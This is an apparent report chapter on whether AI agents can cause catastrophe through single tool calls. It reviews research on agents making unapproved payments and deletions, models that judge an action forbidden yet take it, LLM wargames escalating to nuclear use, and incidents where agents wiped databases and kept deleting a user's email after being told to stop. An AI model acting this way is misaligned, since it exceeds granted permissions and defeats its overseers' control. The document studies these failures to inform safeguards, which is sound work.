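Small open models provide the strongest evidence that judgment doesn't always improve along with skill. In their EffectWorld simulation, Kovalenko and Redchych tested Qwen3-4B, the model from their online-shop experiment, as an office assistant with a calendar, a mailbox and a task list. Each tool has a label describing its effect on the simulated world, so a program can replay a run and count every irreversible call that the user had not approved.

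Qwen3-4B had instructions to ask before doing anything irreversible. In 498 tasks, it deleted things or sent messages without approval 94 times. It asked before about two-thirds of the deletions but rarely before sending an email, perhaps because it didn't treat sending as irreversible, since sending doesn't delete anything.

Training on correct examples raised the model's success rate from 53% to 99%, and one trained version made no unapproved calls. If the model had learned to foresee consequences, its caution should have carried over to the online shop, where all the tools were new to it.

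Its skill carried over to the shopping tasks, where the untrained model completed 74% and two trained versions completed 79% and 83%. But the trained versions paid, cancelled or refunded without asking 37 and 24 times in 547 tasks, compared with 7 times for the untrained model. The trained versions paid without asking in about half or more of the 28 tasks that involved buying something. If the simulated user then objected to the wording of the answer, the trained versions paid again.

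Kovalenko and Redchych think the models had learned to ask before using tools with particular names. So they trained another version with each tool's effect written into its description and some of the tools renamed. This version made 19 unapproved calls instead of 24, a difference that could be due to chance. A version trained to turn down requests that its tools couldn't handle made 64 unapproved calls. It had apparently become better at deciding whether a tool was suitable, but then used suitable tools without asking.

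Three other small models followed the same pattern. They made 1, 2 and 2 unapproved calls in the shop before training, and 45, 6 and 39 afterwards. The earlier counts were low partly because of inability, since one model, Phi-4-mini, rarely managed to call a tool at all. Training raised the models' success rates in the shop by 26 to 41 percentage points, which moved them from harmless failure towards the dangerous middle range.

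### Recognizing the harm and acting anyway

More knowledge might help an agent that doesn't foresee harm, but greater skill might not help one that recognizes the harm and goes ahead anyway. *Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) investigated the second problem in three open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters: Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Mistral Small 3.2.

The researchers gave the models scenarios in which a tool would work but a policy forbade its use, perhaps because nobody had approved the change. In one version, the model had to say whether to allow or block the action. In the other, it had to choose its next action from several tool calls. The researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to each call, without running any of the calls. In 16 of the 60 scenarios, Qwen correctly judged that the action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. Mistral did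 so in 35, and Gemma in all 60.

The models' internal activity still contained information about the danger when they turned from judging to acting, which is evidence against the explanation that they lose track of it. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity while they were judging, then applied it to their activity while they were choosing an action. Given one safe case and one unsafe case, the classifier ranked them correctly 76% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

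The researchers then altered the model's internal activity directly. A change that pushed the model strongly towards a verdict of "block" had only 1.0% to 3.6% as much effect on its choice of action as an equally large change aimed at the action itself. The same thing happened when the model gave its verdict and then chose an action in a single run. The processes behind the verdict and the choice seem to be largely separate.

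They aren't completely separate, though. Adding a written "block" verdict to the prompt made all three models much less inclined to take the action. A scaffold could use this by asking the model for a verdict on each call before sending it, or it could block any call the model had judged unsafe. That would help only with harms the model recognizes.

These three models are far from the frontier, but stronger models have the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face often wrote that they were exceeding their task. Anthropic's researchers examined Mythos 5's internal activity during its reckless actions and concluded that it was "aware that these actions are transgressive", so better foresight alone would not have stopped the model.

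### Training agents to hold back

If judgment doesn't reliably follow from skill, developers might train it separately. But later training for helpfulness might undo the effect, as it often has in chatbots. Plaut tested this on ToolEmu with four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. He trained them first for safety and then for helpfulness, using pairs of runs in which one was better than the other.

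One of the tasks asks for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a patient, without saying how much larger. Before the safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B found that the patient was taking 1,000 mg twice a day and raised the dose to 1,500 mg, which was a guess. Afterward, it asked what the new dose should be.

Plaut trained some models only for safety, some only for helpfulness, and some for safety and then helpfulness. The safety-only models scored higher on safety than the helpfulness-only models, and the models trained for safety and then helpfulness kept 84% of that gain on average. When he reversed the order, the safety training removed almost all of the gain in helpfulness.

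Across all the ways Plaut trained the models, those that gained more safety lost more helpfulness, and the change in one accounted for about 77% of the variation in the other. Training for both at once didn't avoid the trade-off, even though GPT-5.1 and other models in the training data were both safe and helpful. This may be because the combined training used fewer examples. Plaut also hasn't ruled out that the helpfulness training was weak, which would explain why the safety survived it.

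Instructions can make agents safer without additional training. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, told 12 models to quit a task if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. In the probability model, quitting turns a possible destructive action into a harmless failure. Average safety on ToolEmu's three-point scale rose by 0.40, compared with 0.17 when the instructions mentioned that the agent could quit but didn't explain when it should.

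The models responded very differently to the instruction to stop when unsure. Claude Sonnet 4 quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22. GPT-5 was safer to begin with and quit only 12%, and its score rose from 1.78 to 2.11. Llama 3.1 8B never quit, and its score fell slightly. Such an instruction does little for an agent that ignores it or can't tell when it should be unsure, though the weakest agents may need it most.

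Bonagiri and colleagues report that quitting lowered helpfulness by only 0.03 points on average, but this probably understates the loss. ToolEmu's usual helpfulness score partly rewards safety, which is why Plaut changed it for his study. A user whose agent quits 72% of its tasks would surely find it less helpful. If the user then switched to a less cautious agent, the gain in safety would be lost.

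### How fast judgment would have to improve

Developers can therefore improve judgment, and the leading companies seem to be doing so, but the evidence doesn't settle whether they are doing it fast enough. Faisal reported that the length of the tasks agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months. If that continues and people give agents correspondingly longer tasks, the number of steps in a run will double just as often. To keep the risk per run constant, the chance of a destructive mistake at each step would have to halve every 3.6 months, or fall about tenfold each year. Violations have become less common, but nobody has shown that destructive mistakes per step are falling that quickly.

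It is also unclear whether severe mistakes are falling along with minor ones. Suppose that in 1,000 runs each, an older model commits 100 minor violations and one severe one, while a newer model commits 10 minor and one severe. The total has fallen by 89%, but severe violations are as common as before. The τ-bench tests are too small to detect this pattern because they include only 130 runs per model (26 tasks with five attempts each).

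Tests on familiar tools may also be misleading. EffectWorld's trained models would have looked almost perfectly careful in tests run only in the office. When a company connects an agent to its own unusual software, the situation is like the online shop, and the agent's record elsewhere may be little help in predicting whether it will ask first.

Even if the newest models have left the dangerous middle range, older and smaller ones remain in it. Anyone can download Qwen 3 32B and connect it to a database, and its judgment will not improve when a better model is released.

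## Whether a single action can do catastrophic damage

Hosting companies provide a command for deleting databases, and agents have deleted companies' live databases with a single call to it. Most of the things that keep people alive, such as farms, reservoirs and hospitals, have no command that destroys them, so these deletions don't show that a single call could kill thousands of people.

For a single command to cause a catastrophe, some mechanism would have to turn it into enormous harm, the harm would have to happen too fast for anyone to stop, and an agent would need permission to send the command or a way to get that permission.

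A single command could do enormous harm if it acts on something already very dangerous, such as a weapon or a tank of poisonous gas. It could also start a small fault that spreads through connected systems and does a little damage in each of a great many places.

The best guide to whether a single action can do catastrophic damage is what people have done by mistake. People have been sending wrong commands to powerful machines for decades, usually with wider permissions than agents have now. The comparison is imperfect because agents act faster than people and thousands of copies can share a flaw. But if no human mistake had ever come close to causing a catastrophe, it would be hard to believe that an agent's mistake could cause one.

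### Dangerous machines and spreading faults

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers the possibility that, although most inventions so far have been good or mixed, a future one could by default destroy the civilization that invents it. One of his examples is a world in which anybody could make a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. In that world, mass destruction would take only a few easy steps, and an AI agent might manage them without any special access.

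Real nuclear weapons require scarce materials and a large industry, so an agent with poor judgment won't build one by accident. Bostrom claims only that future inventions might remove such obstacles. For now, the danger comes mainly from destructive technology that already exists, and its operators decide which commands can reach it.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however careful their staff are, because they combine complex interaction with tight coupling. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't see at the time. Tight coupling means that each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack for pauses or repairs. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a lecturer falls ill, the class can meet next week. A nuclear power station is both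 complex and tightly coupled, so a fault in one part can spread to several others before the operators have worked out where it began.

Tight coupling weakens one of the better points in the breakdown argument, which is that an agent would have to keep disrupting a power grid faster than engineers could repair it. If the damage spreads by itself, the agent doesn't have to keep going. But the accidents Perrow describes usually need several failures at once, so a single bad command would usually be enough only if other things had already gone wrong.

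A small error can kill thousands of people if it involves something poisonous enough and the safeguards have already failed. In December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the escaping gas killed thousands. How the water got in is still disputed, but several safety systems that might have contained the gas were switched off or out of order.

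### One faulty update on 8.5 million computers

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update to its software for protecting Windows computers from hackers. The update is the closest thing on record to a tool call with worldwide reach. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) of its investigation explains that the software expected 20 input fields, but the update provided 21. The mismatch made the software read memory it shouldn't have, which crashed the computer. Four earlier updates that used the same feature had worked as expected.

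Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike update hit 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to Communications of the ACM's *How CrowdStrike Stopped Everything*. Hospitals cancelled surgeries, airlines grounded planes, and some emergency call centres were down for hours. Axios' *CrowdStrike changes internal testing after global outage* (2024) reported that experts thought it was the largest IT outage in history. Parametrix, a cloud outage insurer, estimated that the outage directly cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, about $5.4 billion.

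The error spread widely because CrowdStrike sent the update to many machines at once. The software also runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one fault can crash the whole computer. Repairs were much slower because technicians had to fix every affected machine by hand, and they were still working four days later, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The biggest-ever global outage*. After ten days, about 99% of CrowdStrike's sensors were back online, which is roughly normal because the number online varies by about 1% from week to week.

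Whether anyone died because of the outage is unclear. One technology executive told Communications of the ACM that it "can easily be said that this cost lives", but that was an opinion, not a count. Deaths are plausible given the size of the outage. If one affected computer in 100,000 had led to a death, 85 people would have died, more than the 50 deaths or serious injuries in California's definition of catastrophic risk.

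The outage could also have been much worse. The crashes generally left the data on the computers intact, so people could recover most of it, although some records were never created because hospitals couldn't update patients' files during the outage. An update that erased the disks could have spread in the same way, and technicians could then have restored the data only from backups.

CrowdStrike has since added a check on the number of fields and now releases updates to one group of computers at a time. If the first group had been 1% of the machines affected, and engineers had stopped the update there, the same programming mistake would have crashed 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

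Narayanan and Kapoor, who are generally sceptical of AI catastrophes, concede in a Knight First Amendment Institute essay on AI as a "normal technology" that misbehaviour by an agent in control of almost every consumer device might cause "catastrophically widespread data loss". The company responsible would eventually go out of business, but they admit that this would be little consolation if the company also caused civilization to collapse. They consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the possibility of accidents, and they want policy to keep control spread out. Their essay also warns about software monoculture, citing the worms that attacked Windows in the 2000s.

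An agent can wipe every device only if somebody has first put every device under its control. Preventing such control would also protect people from hackers and from the company that has it. But the CrowdStrike outage disrupted hospitals and airlines by affecting less than 1% of Windows machines, because so many of CrowdStrike's customers ran essential services. Breaking up the biggest companies would lower the maximum damage, but it would leave the risk from an obscure supplier that hospitals all happen to use.

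Data loss would also only count as a catastrophe in the sense used here if it led to something worse. Society would carry on if everybody lost their photographs, miserable as that would be. But people could die, and the damage might last for years, if a country lost its medical records, bank balances and payrolls at once.

### False alarms of nuclear attack

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of something very dangerous that people control by command. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a massive Soviet attack. Software that simulated an attack was testing NORAD's computers, and the simulated attack somehow appeared on the live display. Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, which *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents,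 calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The error spread because NORAD's system automatically sent its warnings to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Ten fighter planes took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Direct sensor data stopped the alarm from going further, as Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained to President Jimmy Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but neither the satellites nor the radars that should have detected them found anything. Officers at other command centres, who could see this data, noticed the contradictions within a minute. An emergency conference concluded in less than six minutes that the alarm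 was false, without bringing in the president.

Accounts differ on how far the military response went. In *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, Kimball (2019) writes that US bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that the nuclear forces had received no order to raise their alert. Brown was closer to the events, but he had a reason to reassure Carter.

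The PocketOS agent mistook a live system for a test. The opposite happened in 1979, when a test looked like a real attack.

A cheap computer chip caused more false alarms in June 1980. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), by the nuclear-weapons researcher Pavel Podvig, reconstructs them from declassified documents. NORAD constantly sent other command centres a count of incoming missiles, normally zero, so that they could tell the circuits were working. The chip began to put 2s in place of zeros. On June 3, a screen at the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles and then 200. About two minutes later, an officer ordered the bomber crews to their planes to start the engines.

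NORAD reported within a few minutes that no sensor had detected an attack, but the alert lasted 33 minutes. Three days later, the false missiles appeared again while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error, and the Strategic Air Command sent its crews back to their planes.

The message was meant to check the circuits, but it created a new way for them to fail. Perrow similarly argued that safety devices can make a system harder to understand. Podvig also concludes that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee much. The officers could see that the satellites and radars showed no attack, but they still took a display of random numbers seriously. They might have found a detailed assessment from a sophisticated AI even harder to dismiss.

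On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite set off false warnings of five missile launches. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), high clouds above an American missile base had probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, which were designed to detect the bright exhaust of missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, whose job was to check such alarms before passing them on, decided that nobody would start a war with just five missiles and treated the alarm as false.

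Petrov probably didn't prevent a nuclear war single-handedly, though he is sometimes credited with doing so. At least three levels of command above him would have assessed the alarm, and Soviet plans called for firing back only after nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. But he did ask whether a valid-looking computer result made sense, which an agent with poor judgment fails to do. The next year, the Soviet Union began using a second satellite to watch the same missile fields from a very different angle, so it apparently didn't rely on future officers having Petrov's judgment.

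In each case, one error spread through the warning system within minutes and was then independently checked. Brown took this as evidence that the American system corrected its errors before they became dangerous. But according to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan treats the American alarms as "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense. He argues that officials might have reacted more drastically during a political crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time.

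The good outcomes don't settle the disagreement, because there were only five alarms, counting a brief one in May 1980. If each had a 10% chance of leading to nuclear war, there was still a 59% chance that none of them would. The record is therefore compatible with an appalling risk per alarm.

### Making a disaster take more steps

After the 1980 alarms, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff barred force movements unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat, according to a declassified document at the National Security Archive. The rule was meant to prevent a single wrong number on a screen from setting forces in motion.

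Organizations that handle very dangerous things often add steps like this on purpose. The two-person rule is the best-known example. In the control centre for a US land-based missile, two officers must turn their launch switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. An interlock does a similar job without a second person by blocking an action until some condition is met. For example, a switch stops a microwave oven from running with its door open. In a chemical plant, an interlock might keep a valve shut while the pressure behind it is too high.

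The breakdown argument relies on the claim that causing a catastrophe takes many correct steps. This is often true of weapons and chemical plants because people designed them to require those steps, but it stops being true when someone removes the extra steps to save time.

How much an extra step helps depends on whether it fails independently of the others. Suppose each of two officers would wrongly approve an action once in 1,000 cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will approve it once in a million cases. But if both rely on the same faulty screen, the second officer might be wrong in half the cases where the first is wrong. The bad action would then go ahead once in 2,000 cases, only half as often as with one officer.

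The same arithmetic applies when an agent replaces the second officer. Two agents would be a poor pair because models share so many flaws. A person who approves every request without reading it adds no protection.

An interlock also has to be outside the agent's control. If the login that opens the valve can also turn off the interlock, an agent may treat the interlock as an obstacle, as the PocketOS agent did with its mismatched credentials. Physical limits are harder to get around. If the pump that adds a chemical to drinking water is too small to deliver a poisonous dose, no command can make it deliver one.

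### Models with a nuclear option

Several studies have put language models in charge of imaginary countries to see what they would do with nuclear weapons. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), eight agents running the same model each controlled a nation. They took turns choosing actions that ranged from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the results. Most of the models tested tended to escalate, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

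Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had newer models play longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games, against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, both sides secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. These are the shares of each model's games in which it reached the main nuclear thresholds:

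| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

None of the models ever chose one of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, so its restraint without a deadline poorly predicted its behavior under one.

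Two of the three cases of all-out war were accidents. Payne gave the software a small chance of replacing a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorized act. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded campaign of nuclear strikes in the other, and the software turned both into all-out war. A single random error could start all-out war because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far. This fits Sagan's point that the same false alarm is more dangerous in a crisis.

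Models look far more restrained when they answer one question at a time. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds et al., 2026) asked eight models for recommendations on 151 expert-written scenarios. Varying the country and wording and asking each version five times produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about a crisis or conflict, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

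Both studies included GPT-5.2, so different models can't fully explain the gap. Part of the gap arises because a game offers many chances to use a weapon. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games that long. The rest of the gap probably comes from playing against an opponent that is also escalating.

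The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, although only the order of the options had changed. Models recommended nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States, though Jensen and colleagues note that some differences between countries may reflect their real strategies. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese.

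According to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), Xu and colleagues ran 14,400 simulations in 2025 and found that models could take catastrophic actions and deceive people without being told to. They also found that better reasoning often increased the risk.

All of this is weak evidence that an agent could start a nuclear war. The researchers put a nuclear strike on the list of options, which gave the models access they would otherwise lack. A real launch would have to get past people and locks that the simulations left out. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. A model may also respond as if the exercise were a game it is supposed to win, and the list of options can leave out the response it would otherwise give. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small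 sample of the crisis questions, the models chose it in 19% of their answers.

In the probability model, these studies provide evidence about how often an agent would choose a terrible action if it could, but almost none about how many agents can. They do give a good reason not to rely on a model's restraint as a safeguard, since a model can give different answers to the same question.

The more realistic danger is that a model gives bad advice and a person acts on it. Jensen and colleagues warn that models may shape the assessments and options that reach leaders even if humans make every final decision. The person could still catch the mistake, but the officers of June 1980 sent crews to their planes despite having better evidence.

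### Power, water and factories

An agent is more likely to get access to a water pump than to a missile. Power stations, waterworks and factories control physical equipment with computer systems that engineers call operational technology. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries published guidance on using AI in these systems, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies include the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the national cybersecurity centres of Britain, Germany and Australia.

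The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents because connecting them to such equipment raises more complicated safety and security problems than older methods do. CISA notes that engineers have used machine learning and statistical models in critical infrastructure for many years. But a program that predicts when a pump will need repairs is very different from an agent that can turn the pump off, so that history is little evidence of how much access agents have now.

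Marcus Fowler, who runs the government arm of the security company Darktrace, told SC Media that the guidance urges caution about relying mainly on language models for safety decisions. He said they are unpredictable and hard to explain, which creates an unacceptable risk when people's safety is at stake. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* also reports that the guidance calls for training staff not to rely too heavily on AI. The agencies' decision to cover agents suggests that they expect some operators to want them, but it isn't evidence that any plant has already let a language model open a valve by itself.

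For a plant that does connect an agent, the most important choice is whether the agent can only read measurements or can also change settings. Suppose an agent at a waterworks misreads a sensor and concludes that the water needs ten times as much chlorine. An operator might notice the absurd figure if the agent can only send advice. But if it can change the setting itself, the pump starts at once, and the town depends on whatever limit an engineer built into the equipment.

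## Whether early failures keep weak agents away from dangerous tools

An agent at a waterworks can add too much of a chemical to a town's water only if somebody has let it change the dosing pump's settings. If people refuse that kind of access to agents that have botched smaller jobs, the early failures of weak agents protect the public, even when no single run with access would have broken down before causing harm.

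Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that early failures do keep weak agents away from dangerous tools. They are answering a well-known thought experiment about an AI that pursues the goal of making paperclips so literally that it takes over the world's resources. They argue that a system would have to prove itself reliable in less critical settings long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, and that a system without common sense "would fail these earlier tests". For example, if a robot told to fetch paperclips from the store as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal them, people would shut it down at once and redesign it. They consider this screening a basic feature of how organizations adopt technology.

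Their case study is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, has the best safety results and leads the market. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was about to close when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Tesla faces lawsuits and scrutiny from regulators, and they leave its fate open. They believe the companies' approaches to safety helped cause these outcomes.

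Four companies are a small sample, and the lessons came from accidents that hurt people. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a Cruise car dragged one along a San Francisco street in 2023. Regulators could learn from those crashes because each harmed only one person, but a tool that could cause a catastrophe may not cause a smaller accident first.

Narayanan and Kapoor also explain when this kind of learning fails. The harm from a car crash is fairly easy to trace to the product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately. Harm from social media is hard to trace, and neither the market nor regulators did much about it. Agents can cause both kinds of harm. A deleted database is like a crash, because a log shows which command deleted it and when. But if an agent charges a customer twice and reports success, the customer may never find out why it happened.

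"AI as Normal Technology" excludes military AI from its analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual pressures. That leaves out nuclear warning systems, where a wrong command or a false reading could cause a catastrophe. The paper also acknowledges that competition could push companies to deploy AI too early, or that adoption could outpace regulation. As of 2025, it reported no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even where no regulation prevented it.

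### What a trial can detect

The breakdown argument is about a single run, which may last minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about what people do over months or years, and either can be true without the other. A bank might test an agent that never breaks down, see it send money without asking, and reject it before it reaches real accounts. Or a developer might connect an agent that breaks down in nearly every run to a live database on the first afternoon, and then only the breakdowns would protect the database.

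Trials are also much better at detecting clumsiness than bad judgment. In ten trial runs, an agent that gets stuck half the time will almost certainly get stuck at least once. But a destructive failure that happens once in 10,000 runs would probably not show up in 1,000, let alone ten. Early tests therefore remove agents that can't do the work but let through capable ones that occasionally do something destructive.

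Trials can keep the weakest agents away from dangerous tools, but they may miss agents in the dangerous middle range. The paperclip robot would fail its trial because it shows its lack of common sense whenever it is in a hurry. The PocketOS agent's bad judgment caused trouble only when it came across mismatched credentials, which a short trial might not have included.

### Companies that start small

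Many companies deploy agents roughly as Narayanan and Kapoor describe. For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents that were in use or in pilot projects. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. In the probability model, the skilled agent would destroy something in about 1.0% of ten-step runs, compared with 2.9% of thirty-step runs. A person could also check its work before it took another ten steps.

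The teams told Pan and colleagues that they released agents to their own staff first, where errors did less harm and someone could notice them. They also mostly avoided weak models. Of the 20 teams, 17 used commercial models, usually the best they could get, because the model cost little compared with the experts whose time it saved. One of the other three had adapted an open model to maintain infrastructure, because a commercial model would have cost too much for that volume of work. Teams may therefore use a cheaper model near important equipment to save money.

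But these systems had worked well enough to reach users, and their builders were willing to discuss them. Those builders probably didn't include lone developers with live databases, like several of the people whose data agents deleted. Three-quarters of the teams also used no formal benchmark and relied on comparing versions or asking experts. So an agent's "earlier test" may be someone reading its output and judging it good.

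In medicine, access seems to have grown slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor's later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, discusses a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI. Many of the uses were mundane, such as transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Doctors have strong reasons to be careful, because they risk malpractice suits and the loss of their licences.

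In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that new AI capabilities reach everyone at once, whereas earlier technologies spread gradually and gave people time to gain some experience before deciding whether to adopt them. This weakens the original argument. They maintain that people still change their habits slowly, and that most people decide against most uses. That may be true of most people, but a developer can give an agent a powerful tool in an afternoon.

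Anthropic's study of agent autonomy covers a much wider range of customers. It found few irreversible calls. It also found that 80% of calls came from agents with some apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a person involved. Claude made these estimates, and checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures are probably lower. If people supervised irreversible calls no more closely than others, at least 2,000 of the roughly one million calls were irreversible and had nobody involved.

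People also supervised harder work less, with involvement in 87% of the tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step is impractical when there are hundreds. One of the riskier groups of calls involved moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory. Anthropic can't tell which actions were real, and it believes many of the riskiest were tests.

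Anthropic concludes that people, on average, give its models less independence than the models could handle. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but a catastrophe would need only one person to carelessly give an agent too much independence.

### Access that nobody chose to give

The deployment argument depends on somebody looking at an agent's record and deciding what to let it do. At PocketOS, nobody made that decision, because the agent used a token that the company had created for another purpose. Jacobs reports in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Railway had been promoting coding agents to its customers.

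Agents can also inherit their users' permissions. *Critical incident*, a thread on Cursor's support forum, describes an agent that left its project and deleted a Documents folder. Cursor's staff explained that on Windows, any command the agent is allowed to run has the user's permissions, anywhere on the disk. A setting that protects files outside the project covers the agent's editing tools but not deletion commands it runs in a terminal. An agent with its user's permissions starts with all the access the user has built up over the years, without having passed any test.

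Security specialists recommend "least privilege", which means giving each person or program only the access its work requires. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend it for AI. But companies haven't managed it even with ordinary software. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites an analysis of 447,000 workflows, which are automated scripts for jobs such as testing and publishing software, on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Of these workflows, 99.8% had more access than they needed.

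The paper also explains why extra permissions last. Most people and programs never use them, so they cause no accidents and nobody removes them. This is a serious problem for an argument that relies on early failures. Agents are more likely than people or other programs to use their extra permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time.

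### How caution wears off

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others about how they decide what to let agents do. About 56% would never give an agent administrator access to a computer, and 62% would never let one see sensitive data. Most were more willing to give an agent permission if it was working in an isolated environment, where it could do less damage.

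Other answers were less reassuring. About a fifth of respondents said they approved requests by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee who had three hours to deliver some work said they didn't read what the agent produced. Salerno and colleagues point out that people probably understate their own carelessness in a survey.

Nearly a third of respondents said they watched an agent less closely once it had performed reliably several times. The deployment argument recommends building trust gradually like this, which makes sense if an agent's failures are common. But when failures are rare, several good runs are almost no evidence of reliability, and people relax their oversight before the first failure.

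Usage data show a similar change. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5%. Anthropic thinks they had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. Watching is a reasonable way to supervise file edits, which people can reverse, but the PocketOS incident took nine seconds, too little time for anyone to step in.

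Requiring approval for every action is not very safe either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. Another set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

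The group that wrote rules blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, while the group that judged each action blocked about 60%. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that got through in this group. The participants had nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than they would be with a real bank account. Still, Yan's results suggest that people asked to approve an agent's calls often let excessive ones through.

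Narayanan and Kapoor write that when a person must approve every decision, either the person tends to start approving without really checking, or the product loses out to a less safe one. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic cut-offs. Those may well work better, but somebody has to set them up before the agent gets access to dangerous tools.

### An agent that passed its trial

In early 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, first tried OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox, as the deployment argument recommends. It worked well there for weeks and gained her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then connected it to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to delete but not to act until she said so.

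The agent began deleting Yue's email. She told it several times from her phone to stop, in messages that Willison describes, but it carried on until she ran to her computer and stopped it there. Yue said her real inbox was "too huge". An agent can keep only so much text in view, and when it runs out of room, the scaffold replaces the older text with a summary, which is called compaction. This removed her instruction to wait.

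Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that the director had earlier removed every instruction she could find that told the agent to be proactive. She was an expert who had run a trial, taken precautions and given a clear order. The trial did not reveal the fault because the fault appeared only with a full-size inbox. Another month of testing would have made no difference unless she had also used a larger test inbox.

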